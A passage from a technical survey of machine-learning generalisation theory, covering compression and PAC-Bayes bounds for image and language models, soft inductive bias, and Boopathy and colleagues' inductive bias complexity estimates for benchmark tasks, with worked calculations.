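| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135.2% |

For the first network, the divergence is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version that helps when training error is low. Their bound is still nearly five times the measured error, and it applies to a network that draws new random weights for each prediction. The original network had a test error of 1.8%.

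Other researchers used compression instead. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first such guarantee for networks of practical size, an error of at most 96.5% on a task where guessing has an error of 99.9%. The paper describes its bounds as far from tight. It estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. The square-root formula would then bound the network's error at about 36%, compared with a true error of 30%.

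Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They started from random weights and trained only within a random subspace, so that a few thousand coordinates determined the whole network. They rounded each coordinate to one of a few levels and encoded the levels so that common ones took fewer bits. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the network from this encoding. Settings chosen by comparing bounds, such as the dimension of the subspace, add a few bits to the description.

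| Images | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

To get the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training images, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound from the remaining 20%. The bound was best when they left the network unchanged after that, so the procedure amounts to testing it on held-out images. They conclude that bounds of this kind do not explain generalisation, because the learning happens before the prior is set, and the bound does not account for it.

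The 58.2% bound covers all of the learning and comes from a network of 3,500 coordinates that fits in 1.2 kilobytes. The file's size accounts for about 26 percentage points of the bound, so the compressed network must misclassify roughly a third of its training images. On every dataset, compressing the network further makes it fit the training data less well. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46 kilobytes, close to the size hoped for in the 2018 paper, but the bound was still 94.1% because a network that small misclassifies most of its training images.

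The bounds depend on structure in the data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, compressed better than a fully connected network that also had 500,000 weights. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network compressed worse than the fully connected one. With shuffled labels, both networks had bounds of 100%.

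### Bounds for language models

Text complicates the calculation because successive tokens (words or pieces of words) are not independent. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models, in 2024, treated whole documents as the examples. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this required compressing the models so severely that they performed poorly. A second method from 2024 is based on how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again with each training context held fixed, so every token counts as an example.

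Finzi and colleagues refined the second method. In their illustration, a model has 20 training tokens and 3 bits per weight, so it stores about 0.1 nats per training token (one nat is 1.44 bits). The largest term in their bound multiplies this by the loss from guessing, which is ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This term comes to 1.2. Mixing the predictions with a uniform guess, which keeps any single loss from being infinite, adds 0.5, and smaller terms bring the total to about 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8 nats, well below the 11 from guessing. A model with a loss of 3.8 nats is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss.

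Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia family of models, and it improved with model size. But it applies only to new continuations of contexts in the training text, and they acknowledge that generalization to whole new sequences still needs explaining.

Other bounds for language models are only slightly below the loss from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits per token, while guessing gives 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits and guessing gives 17.97.

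The tightest results concern small changes to an existing model, such as tuning a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the choice of prior matters even for prompts. Under a uniform prior, a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has ln(1/P(h)) = 216. With 100 examples, the bound then allows a gap of over 100 percentage points, so it is vacuous unless the prior favours plausible prompts.

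Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied billion-parameter models fine-tuned on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They fine-tuned a model in the usual way, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting very few parameters, and compressed only those parameters. The bound still holds because it depends on the final hypothesis, not on how it was found. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned in the usual way. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, and well above that of the model before fine-tuning.

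These bounds treat the original model as part of the prior, so nothing it learned in pretraining adds to the complexity term. They limit how much fine-tuning can overfit but do not explain why pretraining worked. The fine-tuning problems must also have played no part in pretraining, since the prior must not depend on them.

### Bounds without compression

A bound for a compressed network need not hold for the original network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim guarantees for 30 ImageNet networks as trained, with up to 600 million weights. They divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. Their computable bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts but not on the network. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%.

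The theorem behind this figure cannot hold for every network. With the same regions, the extra term would add at most 30 percentage points to the training error of any other network. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the bound on its test error would be below 35%, but the actual error was 99.9%. The certificates are unproven unless some further condition excludes such networks.

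The countable-hypothesis bound uses the prior probability of the learned hypothesis alone. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, May 2026) instead uses the combined prior probability of all hypotheses whose losses are close to those of the learned one, which also works when the class is continuous. Li and Xu call the negative logarithm of this probability the pointwise dimension.

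For fully connected networks, they show that the gap is at most √(R/n), up to constant factors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, R is the sum over layers of each layer's size times the number of directions in which its inputs vary noticeably. If training makes the features in a wide layer vary in only a few directions, that layer adds little to R.

Li and Xu measured R for residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights rose from 269,000 to 1.7 million and the estimated VC dimension from 67 million to 2.7 billion. The generalisation gap shrank from 7.5 to 5.8 points, and R also fell, from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, although it rose at one intermediate size. On MNIST, R fell steadily with width, while the gap stayed near 2 points without a clear trend.

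The bound is still vacuous as a numerical guarantee. For the largest residual network, √(2,600,000/50,000) is about 7, or 700 percentage points, before any constant factors. The version that uses only training data also relies on an unproved condition, roughly that the training images give the same important directions as fresh images would. Li and Xu list this as an open problem.

### Soft inductive bias

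Wilson argues that deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to describe neural networks, but considers the already available PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds sufficient to explain the behaviour that others found puzzling.

His central idea is soft inductive bias, which means a preference among hypotheses that rules none of them out. His main example is a polynomial of high order, fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

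penalty = γ·w_1² + γ²·w_2² + γ³·w_3² + …, with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest fit is the line, however many higher terms are available. If the data are noise, the same model can use the higher terms to fit them perfectly. Wilson compared polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalised polynomial of order 15 on three problems, using training sets of various sizes. The penalised one was as good as the others or better every time. Simple models of this sort also reproduce double descent, which suggests that neither phenomenon is peculiar to neural networks.

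A soft preference is also safer than a restriction when the assumption is only partly true. Wilson cites experiments with networks that prefer, but do not require, predictions that stay the same when the input is rotated. On molecules, where this symmetry is exact, these networks did as well as ones with the symmetry built in, and they did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

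Preferring simple hypotheses helps only if real tasks have simple solutions. In their 2023 reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They found that architectures designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated fields, and that language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before training.

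The raw labels of the CIFAR-10 training set take up 20.3 kilobytes. Given the images, Lotfi and colleagues encoded the labels in 8.6 kilobytes, using a compressed network and corrections for its mistakes. Fewer than one in 2^95,000 random labellings could be shortened that much.

Wilson argues convincingly that, in theory, a model class that can fit anything can still generalise well, and this was provable before 2016. But nobody had computed a non-vacuous bound for a network with more weights than examples before 2017, so the older theory did not yet show that this was true of real networks. Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists the way networks learn their own features among their distinctive properties.

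### Why training finds compressible networks

A compression bound starts from a trained network that turned out to be compressible. It does not explain why training produced that network when many incompressible ones fit the same data.

Finzi and colleagues, including Wilson, came closest to explaining why language models generalize. In their argument, a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a network on the text sent so far and use its current predictions to encode the next token. The length of the whole message, in nats, is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final network gives an estimate of how much information the network has absorbed. For the Pythia models, this grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so larger models stored less per weight. However, the calculation takes the shape of the training curve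 as given, and Finzi and colleagues say it shows that complexity is low but not why.

The bounds are also poor guides to the true error. A small file guarantees a small gap, but Lotfi and colleagues do not claim the converse, so a network that compresses poorly may still generalise well. Their bounds favour networks with only slightly more weights than training examples, whereas in practice larger networks tend to do better. They think better compression methods might make the bounds favour larger networks instead.

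### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose replacing guarantees with accurate predictions of average behaviour. They call their hoped-for theory learning mechanics, by analogy with statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Their theory would describe training through a few summary quantities, and experiments could refute it. They think the statistical and compression accounts are probably right that networks favour simple functions, but that someone still has to work out how architecture, data and training cause this.

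They point to simplified networks in which this is already possible. A deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units, learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first if training begins from suitable weights. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This could be one reason training reaches compressible solutions, though researchers still dispute whether the optimiser or the architecture matters more.

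Very wide networks are a second case. With the usual scale of starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Theorists can then calculate its expected test error for a given target and input distribution, and the results match experiments closely. But such a network doesn't learn new features, so the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. If the output layer starts at a smaller scale, the features change during training, but the mathematics becomes much harder.

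The clearest practical result so far is a rule for scaling a network's settings with its width, which lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners still make little use of theory in their everyday work. Each of the solvable nonlinear models captures only some aspects of learning, and no common framework connects them yet.

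## 2019 to 2023: defining the inductive bias that a task requires

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines how much inductive bias a task requires using the share of hypotheses that do well on new data among all those that fit the same training data. If most of them do well, almost any way of choosing one will work, but if only one in a trillion does, something other than the data must pick it out. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds do not measure this share, though a 1990 paper on small networks and a 2019 essay on intelligence had each come close to the idea.

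### Accuracy among the hypotheses that fit

In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) explored an entire ensemble of networks with binary weights on a simple Boolean problem. For each training set size, they computed the average accuracy of the networks that fitted the data and an entropy that measures how many there were. They showed that the learning curve depends only on how accuracy is distributed over the ensemble before training.

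The reason is that a hypothesis with accuracy g fits n independent examples with probability g^n. If a share ρ(g) of the hypotheses has accuracy g at the start, the expected share that has this accuracy and also fits the data is g^n·ρ(g). The average accuracy of the hypotheses that fit is then roughly

(sum of g^(n+1)·ρ(g) over all g) / (sum of g^n·ρ(g) over all g).

Suppose 1% of the hypotheses are perfect and the other 99% are right half the time. Their average accuracy is 50.5%. Ten examples eliminate all but about one in 1,024 of the bad hypotheses, so 91% of those that remain are perfect and the average accuracy rises to 96%. Six years later, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues sorted hypotheses by error in the same way to derive their bounds.

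Cohn and Tesauro cited the work of Schwartz and colleagues as a way to calculate the expected error, which the VC theorems only bound. But the calculation requires the distribution of accuracy over the networks of one architecture, so the result depends on both the architecture and the task.

### Chollet's generalisation difficulty

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wanted to separate intelligence from skill. A developer can make a system very good at one task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, but skill gained in these ways does not show that the system can generalise. He therefore needed a measure of how far a task goes beyond its training examples.

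He based it on Kolmogorov complexity, written H(s) for an object s. Let H(s|t) be the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t. Let Train be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and Sol the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol|Train) / H(Sol).

If Sol is 1,000 bits long, and turning Train into Sol takes a program of 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. (Chollet describes the ratio as the fraction of the solution that Train explains, but the formula gives the fraction that Train leaves unexplained.)

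In Chollet's example, the training points are x = −0.75, labelled false, and x = 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest programs that fits them outputs "true" when x > 0. It mislabels the test point x = −0.1, whose label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the test point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping more information than fitting past data does, because the shortest account of past data discards information that may later be useful.

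The measure is zero whenever the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the test, even if that program is long and hard to find. In effect, it counts only what a learner needs beyond a preference for short programs.

A second version of the formula gives the program access to the learner's initial state as well as to Train, so relevant built-in knowledge lowers the difficulty. Chollet also measures that knowledge separately, as the fraction by which the initial state reduces H(Sol). He defines experience as the relevant new information the learner receives during training. Intelligence is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, and averaged over tasks.

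Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the ratio depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. If the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that requires every program to begin with a million zeros, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1. Gurevich accepts that one could choose a language carefully and keep to it. But Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in any language, and no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it.

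### The definition

Boopathy and colleagues also measured the information needed beyond the training data, but they used shares of a hypothesis space instead of program lengths. They wanted a new measure because sample complexity presupposes a model class and so doesn't account for choosing one. In the mail example, 250 messages are enough to choose among the conjunctions. That number doesn't include the knowledge that the right rule is a conjunction, which narrows the possibilities far more than the messages do.

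Inductive bias complexity, written I here, is

I = −log P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data),

where the hypothesis is a random draw from the hypothesis space. With logarithms to base 2, I is in bits. An interpolating hypothesis drawn at random generalises with probability 2^(−I), so 20 bits means that about one in a million does. The general definition allows some training error, but Boopathy and colleagues work only with hypotheses that have none. This suits large networks better than tasks with noisy labels, where a good hypothesis should not fit every example.

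The hypothesis space must contain the target and, ideally, every model class that anyone might reasonably try. Boopathy and colleagues treat all hypotheses in the space as equally likely. They call the space a mathematical tool for analysing the task, and it is not the model class of any actual learner.

We can also write the definition as a subtraction. The probability that a random hypothesis both fits the data and generalises is P(fits) times P(generalises | fits), so

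I = −log P(fits and generalises) − [−log P(fits)].

The first term is the total information needed to single out the hypotheses that do both. The term in square brackets is the part that the training data supply, and inductive bias must supply the rest.

The measure doesn't specify what form the bias should take. Two architectures can supply the same number of bits in different ways, and a restrictive class supplies few useful bits if its restrictions don't suit the task. Under Haussler's measure from the 1980s, by contrast, a smaller VC dimension always meant a stronger bias. Boopathy and colleagues point out that some vision transformers do better than convolutional networks on ImageNet, although transformers are arguably less constrained. Under the new measure, these transformers supply more bias for that task than the convolutional networks do.

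### Two worked examples

Let the hypothesis space contain every Boolean function of m binary features, all equally likely. There are 2^m inputs and 2^(2^m) functions. After n distinct examples, 2^(2^m − n) functions still fit. Only one of them is the target, so exact generalisation requires

I = 2^m − n bits.

Each example supplies exactly one bit, regardless of the target function. A mail filter that should never flag anything requires as much inductive bias as one whose correct labels are random, because simple functions have no advantage in the hypothesis space.

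With three features and six examples, four functions remain and I is 2 bits. If all eight inputs are equally likely and the learner may get one wrong, three of the four functions are good enough, and I falls to 0.4 bits. For the 20-feature mail filter, exact generalisation after 250 distinct messages requires 1,048,326 bits. Allowing 10% error on equally likely inputs lowers this to about 557,000 bits. With the same allowance, I falls to one bit only when the learner has seen four-fifths of all inputs, because random guesses on the remaining fifth are then wrong on about a tenth of the total.

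Before any data arrive, restricting the filter to conjunctions supplies all but 32 of the bits needed, and the messages have to supply the rest.

In the second example, some hypotheses are much easier to eliminate than others. Suppose a 2^(−20) share of the hypotheses is perfect and each of the rest is right half the time. After n examples, the expected share that is imperfect but still fits is about 2^(−n), so

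I ≈ log₂(1 + 2^(20−n)).

This is about 20 − n bits until n gets close to 20. It is 10 bits after 10 examples, 1 bit after 20 and about 0.001 bits after 30.

If the other hypotheses are right 90% of the time instead, each example eliminates only a tenth of them and supplies about 0.15 bits. Reducing I to 1 bit then takes about 132 examples. The total information needed is still 20 bits, but more examples are needed to supply it because the wrong hypotheses are harder to tell from the perfect ones.

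Both calculations use the *expected* number of surviving hypotheses, but a particular training set can leave a very different number. Suppose all the imperfect hypotheses are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs. They all survive, and I stays at 20 bits, until the first example from that tenth eliminates them all, which takes only ten examples on average. The expected number of survivors is the same as before, but it is misleading here because after 132 examples either every imperfect hypothesis has survived, which has a chance of about one in a million, or none has.

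### The share of good hypotheses within a model class

Researchers have worked out how test error is distributed among interpolating hypotheses for some model classes. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) reports that the overwhelming majority of these hypotheses have much smaller test error than the worst one. As the models grow, the test errors concentrate sharply around a single value.

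In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers under two models of data with d Gaussian features. They proved that when examples are few enough compared with features, the share of interpolating classifiers with a given test error is roughly e^(−d·R), where the rate R depends on the error and is zero at one typical value. All but an exponentially small share of these classifiers therefore have nearly the same test error.

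The same result gives the inductive bias complexity within this class. I is close to zero for a target error above the typical value and grows in proportion to d for a lower target. If R were 0.01 at the target error and d were 10,000, a fraction e^(−100) of the interpolating classifiers would reach that error, and I would be 144 bits.

Chen and El Alaoui also compared the typical error with the errors of two efficient methods, gradient descent and a linear program. When features far outnumber examples, both methods had lower error than the vast majority of interpolating classifiers. The algorithms therefore add bias beyond the restriction to linear rules.

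### A proved upper bound

Boopathy and colleagues wanted a measure for a much broader space, in which nobody can count the hypotheses that generalise. They therefore proved an upper bound on I. A vector of parameters, θ, describes each hypothesis, and θ* describes the target. The output error of a hypothesis at an input is its output minus the correct output. The theorem has three main assumptions:

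- The loss depends only on the output error, and is zero only when the output is correct.
- Changing the output by some amount changes the loss by at most λ times that amount.
- Moving from one input to another changes the output error by at most κ times the distance between the inputs, times the distance between θ and θ*.

The third condition is a simplified form of theirs. It holds, for example, for straight lines through the origin, f(x) = θx. The output error at x is (θ − θ*)x, so moving from x to x′ changes it by |θ − θ*|·|x − x′|, and κ = 1. Squared error meets the conditions on the loss if outputs are bounded, but zero-one loss doesn't, because a tiny change in output can flip a label. Boopathy and colleagues say that training normally replaces zero-one loss with a smooth substitute anyway.

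The proof uses the fact that an interpolating hypothesis is exactly right at every training input, so it cannot be far wrong nearby:

1. Take an interpolating hypothesis θ, a test input x and a training input x′. The output error at x′ is zero.
2. By the third assumption, the output error at x is at most κ times the distance from x to x′, times the distance from θ to θ*.
3. By the second assumption, the loss at x is at most λ times this.
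4. Pair test inputs with training inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average, W, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Averaging the loss over the pairs shows that the test error is at most λκW times the distance from θ to θ*.

Every interpolating hypothesis within a distance of ε/(λκW) from the target therefore has a test error of at most ε. This gives the theorem:

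I ≤ −log P(distance from θ to θ* ≤ ε/(λκW) | θ fits the training data).

It is only an upper bound because hypotheses further from the target may generalise too.

W measures how well the training inputs cover the test inputs. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly around a circle with a circumference of 1. With 10 evenly spaced training inputs, the average distance from a test input to its partner is 0.025. With 20, it halves to 0.0125, which doubles the radius within which the theorem guarantees generalisation. If the training inputs evenly cover only half of the circle, W stays near 0.125 however many there are. The theorem allows the training and test inputs to come from different distributions, but a mismatch raises the bound.

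### From the bound to an estimate

To compute a number from the theorem, Boopathy and colleagues had to choose a hypothesis space and estimate volumes in it. Their calculation combines exact counts with rough approximations, and they say they aimed to capture general trends, not precise values.

The space contains only band-limited functions, which cannot oscillate faster than a chosen cutoff frequency. Boopathy (2023), in a talk with the same title as the paper, explained that a space of all functions would include ones that match the target everywhere except for a jump at a single point. Such a space has infinitely many dimensions, and practically every task would require infinite information.

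The cutoff comes from the task's resolution, the smallest change in the input that should matter. For classification, Boopathy and colleagues use the smallest distance between examples of different classes. At the talk, an audience member called this "a little circular", since the space used to judge the task depends on the data someone decided to provide. Boopathy replied that some restriction is unavoidable and that tasks with finer distinctions can reasonably count as harder.

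The first approximation places the data for each of the C classes on a separate sphere of dimension m and radius r. (The surface of a globe has m = 2.) Test inputs are spread evenly over the spheres, and the n training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The model has bounded inputs, an even density and classes that don't overlap, though real images do not lie on spheres.

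On a circle, every band-limited function is a sum of sines and cosines. On a sphere, functions called spherical harmonics take their place. They come in degrees 0, 1, 2 and so on, and those of degree k have frequency √(k(k + m − 1)). The cutoff frequency is M = 2πr divided by the resolution. If K is the highest degree below the cutoff, the number of harmonics is

E = (m + K choose m) + (m + K − 1 choose m).

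This count is exact. For m = 2 it equals (K + 1)².

A hypothesis has C outputs on each of C spheres, so it consists of C² separate functions. Boopathy and colleagues give every harmonic a real and an imaginary coefficient, which makes 2C²E coefficients in all. (Real-valued outputs would need only half as many.) Each training example fixes C outputs and so removes C dimensions, provided its equations are independent of the others. The interpolating hypotheses therefore form a flat region with

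2C²E − nC

dimensions. The formula breaks down when n exceeds 2CE, because the number of dimensions would then be negative.

Next comes the volume of this region. If outputs have size at most b, the vector of coefficients has length at most bC. Boopathy and colleagues treat the region as a round disk with that radius. The flatness is exact in this space, because outputs are linear in the coefficients, but the round shape is an assumption. The share of a D-dimensional disk that lies in a smaller disk inside it is the ratio of the radii raised to the power D. Halving the smaller radius therefore adds D bits to the estimate. With the radius from the theorem, this gives

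I ≈ (2C²E − nC)·log(bCλκW/ε).

To estimate W, one of the two remaining quantities, they divide the spheres into n equal cubes, one around each training example, and estimate the average distance within a cube. This estimate shrinks as n^(−1/m), the same rate that Bahri and colleagues found for the distance between neighbouring examples. To check it, they sampled between 10 and 500 points on spheres of 3 to 19 dimensions. On logarithmic axes, W fell in a straight line as n grew, more slowly in higher dimensions, as expected. When they plotted W against dimension, the fit was less exact, and W was above the trend in the highest dimensions.

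They estimate κ as K√C/r, based on how steep a single harmonic can be. A sum of many harmonics can be steeper than any one of them, so this estimate may understate κ. The final estimate is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper bound, even though the theorem is one.

### Dimension and resolution

The first factor in the estimate, 2C²E − nC, largely determines its size because everything else is inside a logarithm. A grid illustrates how this factor grows. If each of the m input directions is divided into ten cells, the grid has 10^m cells, and a hypothesis assigns an output to each one. Adding a direction multiplies the number of cells by ten, while doubling the resolution multiplies it by 2^m.

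The table below is for ten classes, 1,000 training examples, outputs of size at most 1, and an allowed output error, ε/λ, of 0.01.

| Dimension m | Highest degree K | Harmonics E | Dimensions left after training | Estimate of I in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 121 | 14,200 | 180,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 441 | 78,200 | 1.07 million |
| 14 | 10 | 2.8 million | 556 million | 8.5 billion |
| 14 | 20 | 2.2 billion | 442 billion | 7.2 trillion |

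At m = 2, doubling K multiplies E by 3.6. Raising m from 2 to 14 at K = 10 multiplies E by about 23,000. With K = 10, the 1,000 examples remove 41% of the original 24,200 dimensions in the two-dimensional task and about one in 56,000 dimensions in the 14-dimensional task.

Boopathy and colleagues summarise this by saying inductive bias complexity is exponential in intrinsic dimension but only polynomial in resolution. But the polynomial has degree m, so resolution matters a great deal when m is large. At m = 14, doubling K multiplies E by about 800.

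The comparison also depends on whether K or the cutoff frequency is held fixed. The third row keeps K at 10, but at a fixed cutoff, K falls as m rises. A cutoff of 10.5 allows degrees up to 10 when m = 2 but only up to 5 when m = 14, so E rises from 121 to 14,688 rather than to 2.8 million. At m = 111, the same cutoff allows only constant functions. E grows exponentially only if the cutoff is large compared with the dimension.

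In this space, Parseval's identity, which Boopathy and colleagues use to bound the coefficients, also gives a more direct way to find which hypotheses generalise. The average squared output error on test inputs equals the squared distance from θ to θ* divided by C, so a hypothesis has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01 exactly when it lies within 0.01·√C of the target. With the same disk, this gives 8.3 bits per remaining dimension, compared with 12.7 to 16.3 in the table, and the totals would fall by between a third and a half. The estimates are therefore so large mainly because of the number of dimensions, rather than the use of the general theorem.

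Boopathy said in answer to a question at the talk that the plotted estimates were all upper bounds. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) also describes the 2023 result as an upper bound, and offers a method for computing the required inductive bias in other hypothesis spaces. An upper bound can be much looser for one task than for another, so a higher estimate does not prove that a task requires more inductive bias.

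## 2023 to 2024: estimates for benchmark tasks and what they depend on

The formula of Boopathy and colleagues needs only a few numbers about a task, so they could apply it to image classification, few-shot learning and control problems. Their estimates range from billions of bits for balancing a pendulum to about 10^145 bits for recognising handwritten characters from one example each. A follow-up paper in 2024 estimated the same quantity by sampling and got between 1 and 2,857 bits.

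### Inputs and results in 2023

The pendulum is the easiest case to check by hand. The learner chooses which way to push based on an angle and an angular velocity, so the intrinsic dimension m is 2. For control tasks, Boopathy and colleagues replace the spheres with a cube of side 2π, and they set both the resolution and the target error to 0.001. About 124 million frequencies lie below the resulting cutoff, each with two coefficients, for a total of 248 million coefficients. The 10,000 observations determine 10,000 of these. Each remaining coefficient takes 17.8 bits to specify, which gives a total of 4.4 billion bits.

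Images are harder because their intrinsic dimension isn't known in advance. If images vary in m directions, about 2^m times as many neighbours lie within twice the distance of an image. Boopathy and colleagues estimated m from images' distances to their five nearest neighbours, using 2,000 randomly chosen images for ImageNet. To set the resolution, they needed the distance between the closest two images from different classes. ImageNet has too many pairs to check, so they extrapolated from the closest of 40,000 random pairs and averaged ten such estimates. They treated each image as a vector of pixel values and set the radius r to the length of the longest vector.

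| Task | Intrinsic dimension m | Resolution | Target error | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 2.4 | 0.1% | 1 × 10^16 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 19 | 1.6 | 1% | 1 × 10^31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | 2.8 | 1% | 3 × 10^32 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 65 | 10% | about 10^41 |

The target errors are roughly what good published models achieve. They have little effect on the estimates because the target appears only inside a logarithm. Loosening MNIST's target from 0.1% to 1% lowers its estimate from 1.09 × 10^16 to 9.03 × 10^15 bits.

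The largest estimate, about 10^145 bits, is for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each image is a simple line drawing, but the learner receives one example of each of 20 characters and must output a classifier for new images of them. The estimate is large because the dimensions of the 20 input images add up and the output consists of all the classifier's coefficients.

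Boopathy and colleagues give three different figures for ImageNet: 2.48 × 10^43 bits in their appendix on inputs, 3.55 × 10^41 in their appendix on other targets, and 2.461 × 10^41 in their table of architectures. The last figure is for the best model, whose error is slightly above the 10% target. The exponent 43 is probably a misprint, since 2.48 is close to the table's 2.461. The other discrepancy looks like a difference in units, since 2.461 × 10^41 nats is 3.55 × 10^41 bits.

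### Sensitivity to resolution and scale

A factor of 100 would matter little here anyway, because small changes in the inputs change the estimate by more than that. The published figures for ImageNet fit a radius of about 950, which is the length of an all-white image after the standard rescaling of ImageNet pixels. At that radius, making the resolution 5% finer multiplies the estimate by about eight, and making it twice as fine multiplies the estimate by about 10^14. Boopathy and colleagues also varied ImageNet's resolution and acknowledge that it has a "critical effect".

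Resolution and radius also account for much of the difference between tasks. The published scores imply a cutoff frequency of about 44 for MNIST and 217 for SVHN. SVHN's cutoff is higher partly because its resolution is finer, but mostly because its radius is more than three times as large, since photographs can be bright all over while MNIST images are mainly black. Raising MNIST's dimension from 14 to 19 without changing its cutoff would multiply the number of harmonics by only about 100. Most of the gap between the two tasks therefore comes from the higher cutoff, which accounts for 10 to 13 of the 15 orders of magnitude, depending on whether the cutoff or the dimension is changed first.

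### Why more data barely change the estimate

Boopathy and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet examples by many orders of magnitude, and their estimate of the inductive bias required stayed on the same scale. They conclude that training data provide little information compared with inductive bias.

Under this formula, the number of training examples can hardly affect the estimate. The main factor is 2C²E − nC, where C is the number of classes, E the number of harmonics and n the number of examples. ImageNet's 1.28 million examples in 1,000 classes remove 1.28 billion dimensions from a total of roughly 10^40. MNIST's training set removes about one dimension in a billion. The Wasserstein distance also depends on n, shrinking as n^(−1/m), but it is inside the logarithm. At m = 48, ten times as many examples lower the estimate by about 0.3%.

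Boopathy and colleagues reply that this reflects something real, because without strong assumptions an example constrains the function only near that example, whereas an inductive bias can constrain it everywhere. They estimate that covering the range of ImageNet images at a spacing of 65 would take about 10^153 examples, and they expect that even this many would at most roughly halve the required inductive bias.

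The figure of 10^153 examples does not fit their formula. The factor 2C²E − nC reaches zero at about 10^37 examples, when there are as many equations as coefficients, so the estimate should be zero long before 10^153. The figure also uses a different scale from the ImageNet estimate, with pixel values from 0 to 255, which makes the radius about 99,000. Using that radius in the formula and keeping the resolution at 65 would raise ImageNet's estimate from about 10^41 to about 10^138 bits.

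The qualitative argument still holds, since a learner that assumes only a frequency limit needs examples almost everywhere. But learners in use start with far stronger assumptions, and the same 1.28 million photographs can take them from guessing to accurate classification. The argument therefore doesn't show that data contribute little to these learners.

### All-zero and random targets

Boopathy and colleagues also replaced ImageNet's labels. In one version, the correct output is zero for every image. In another, the target is a function drawn at random from the hypothesis space, so neighbouring images get similar outputs but there is no other pattern. If the hypothesis space stays the same, the estimate in both cases is 3.55 × 10^41 bits, the same as for the real labels.

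They attribute this to counting all hypotheses in the space equally, which gives structured functions no advantage over random ones, as with the Boolean functions in the mail-filter example.

The estimate for the all-zero task can also drop to 0 bits. Boopathy and colleagues normally choose the hypothesis space to suit the task's resolution, and a function that is zero everywhere has no smallest change that matters. Applied to this task, their procedure leaves only the correct hypothesis in the space. The task therefore scores 0 bits if the designer of the measurement chooses a new space, and 3.55 × 10^41 bits if the designer keeps ImageNet's.

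Labels affect the estimate in only two ways. They determine the number of classes, and they set the resolution by determining which pairs of images belong to different classes. Once those two numbers are fixed, whether the labels follow a simple rule makes no difference.

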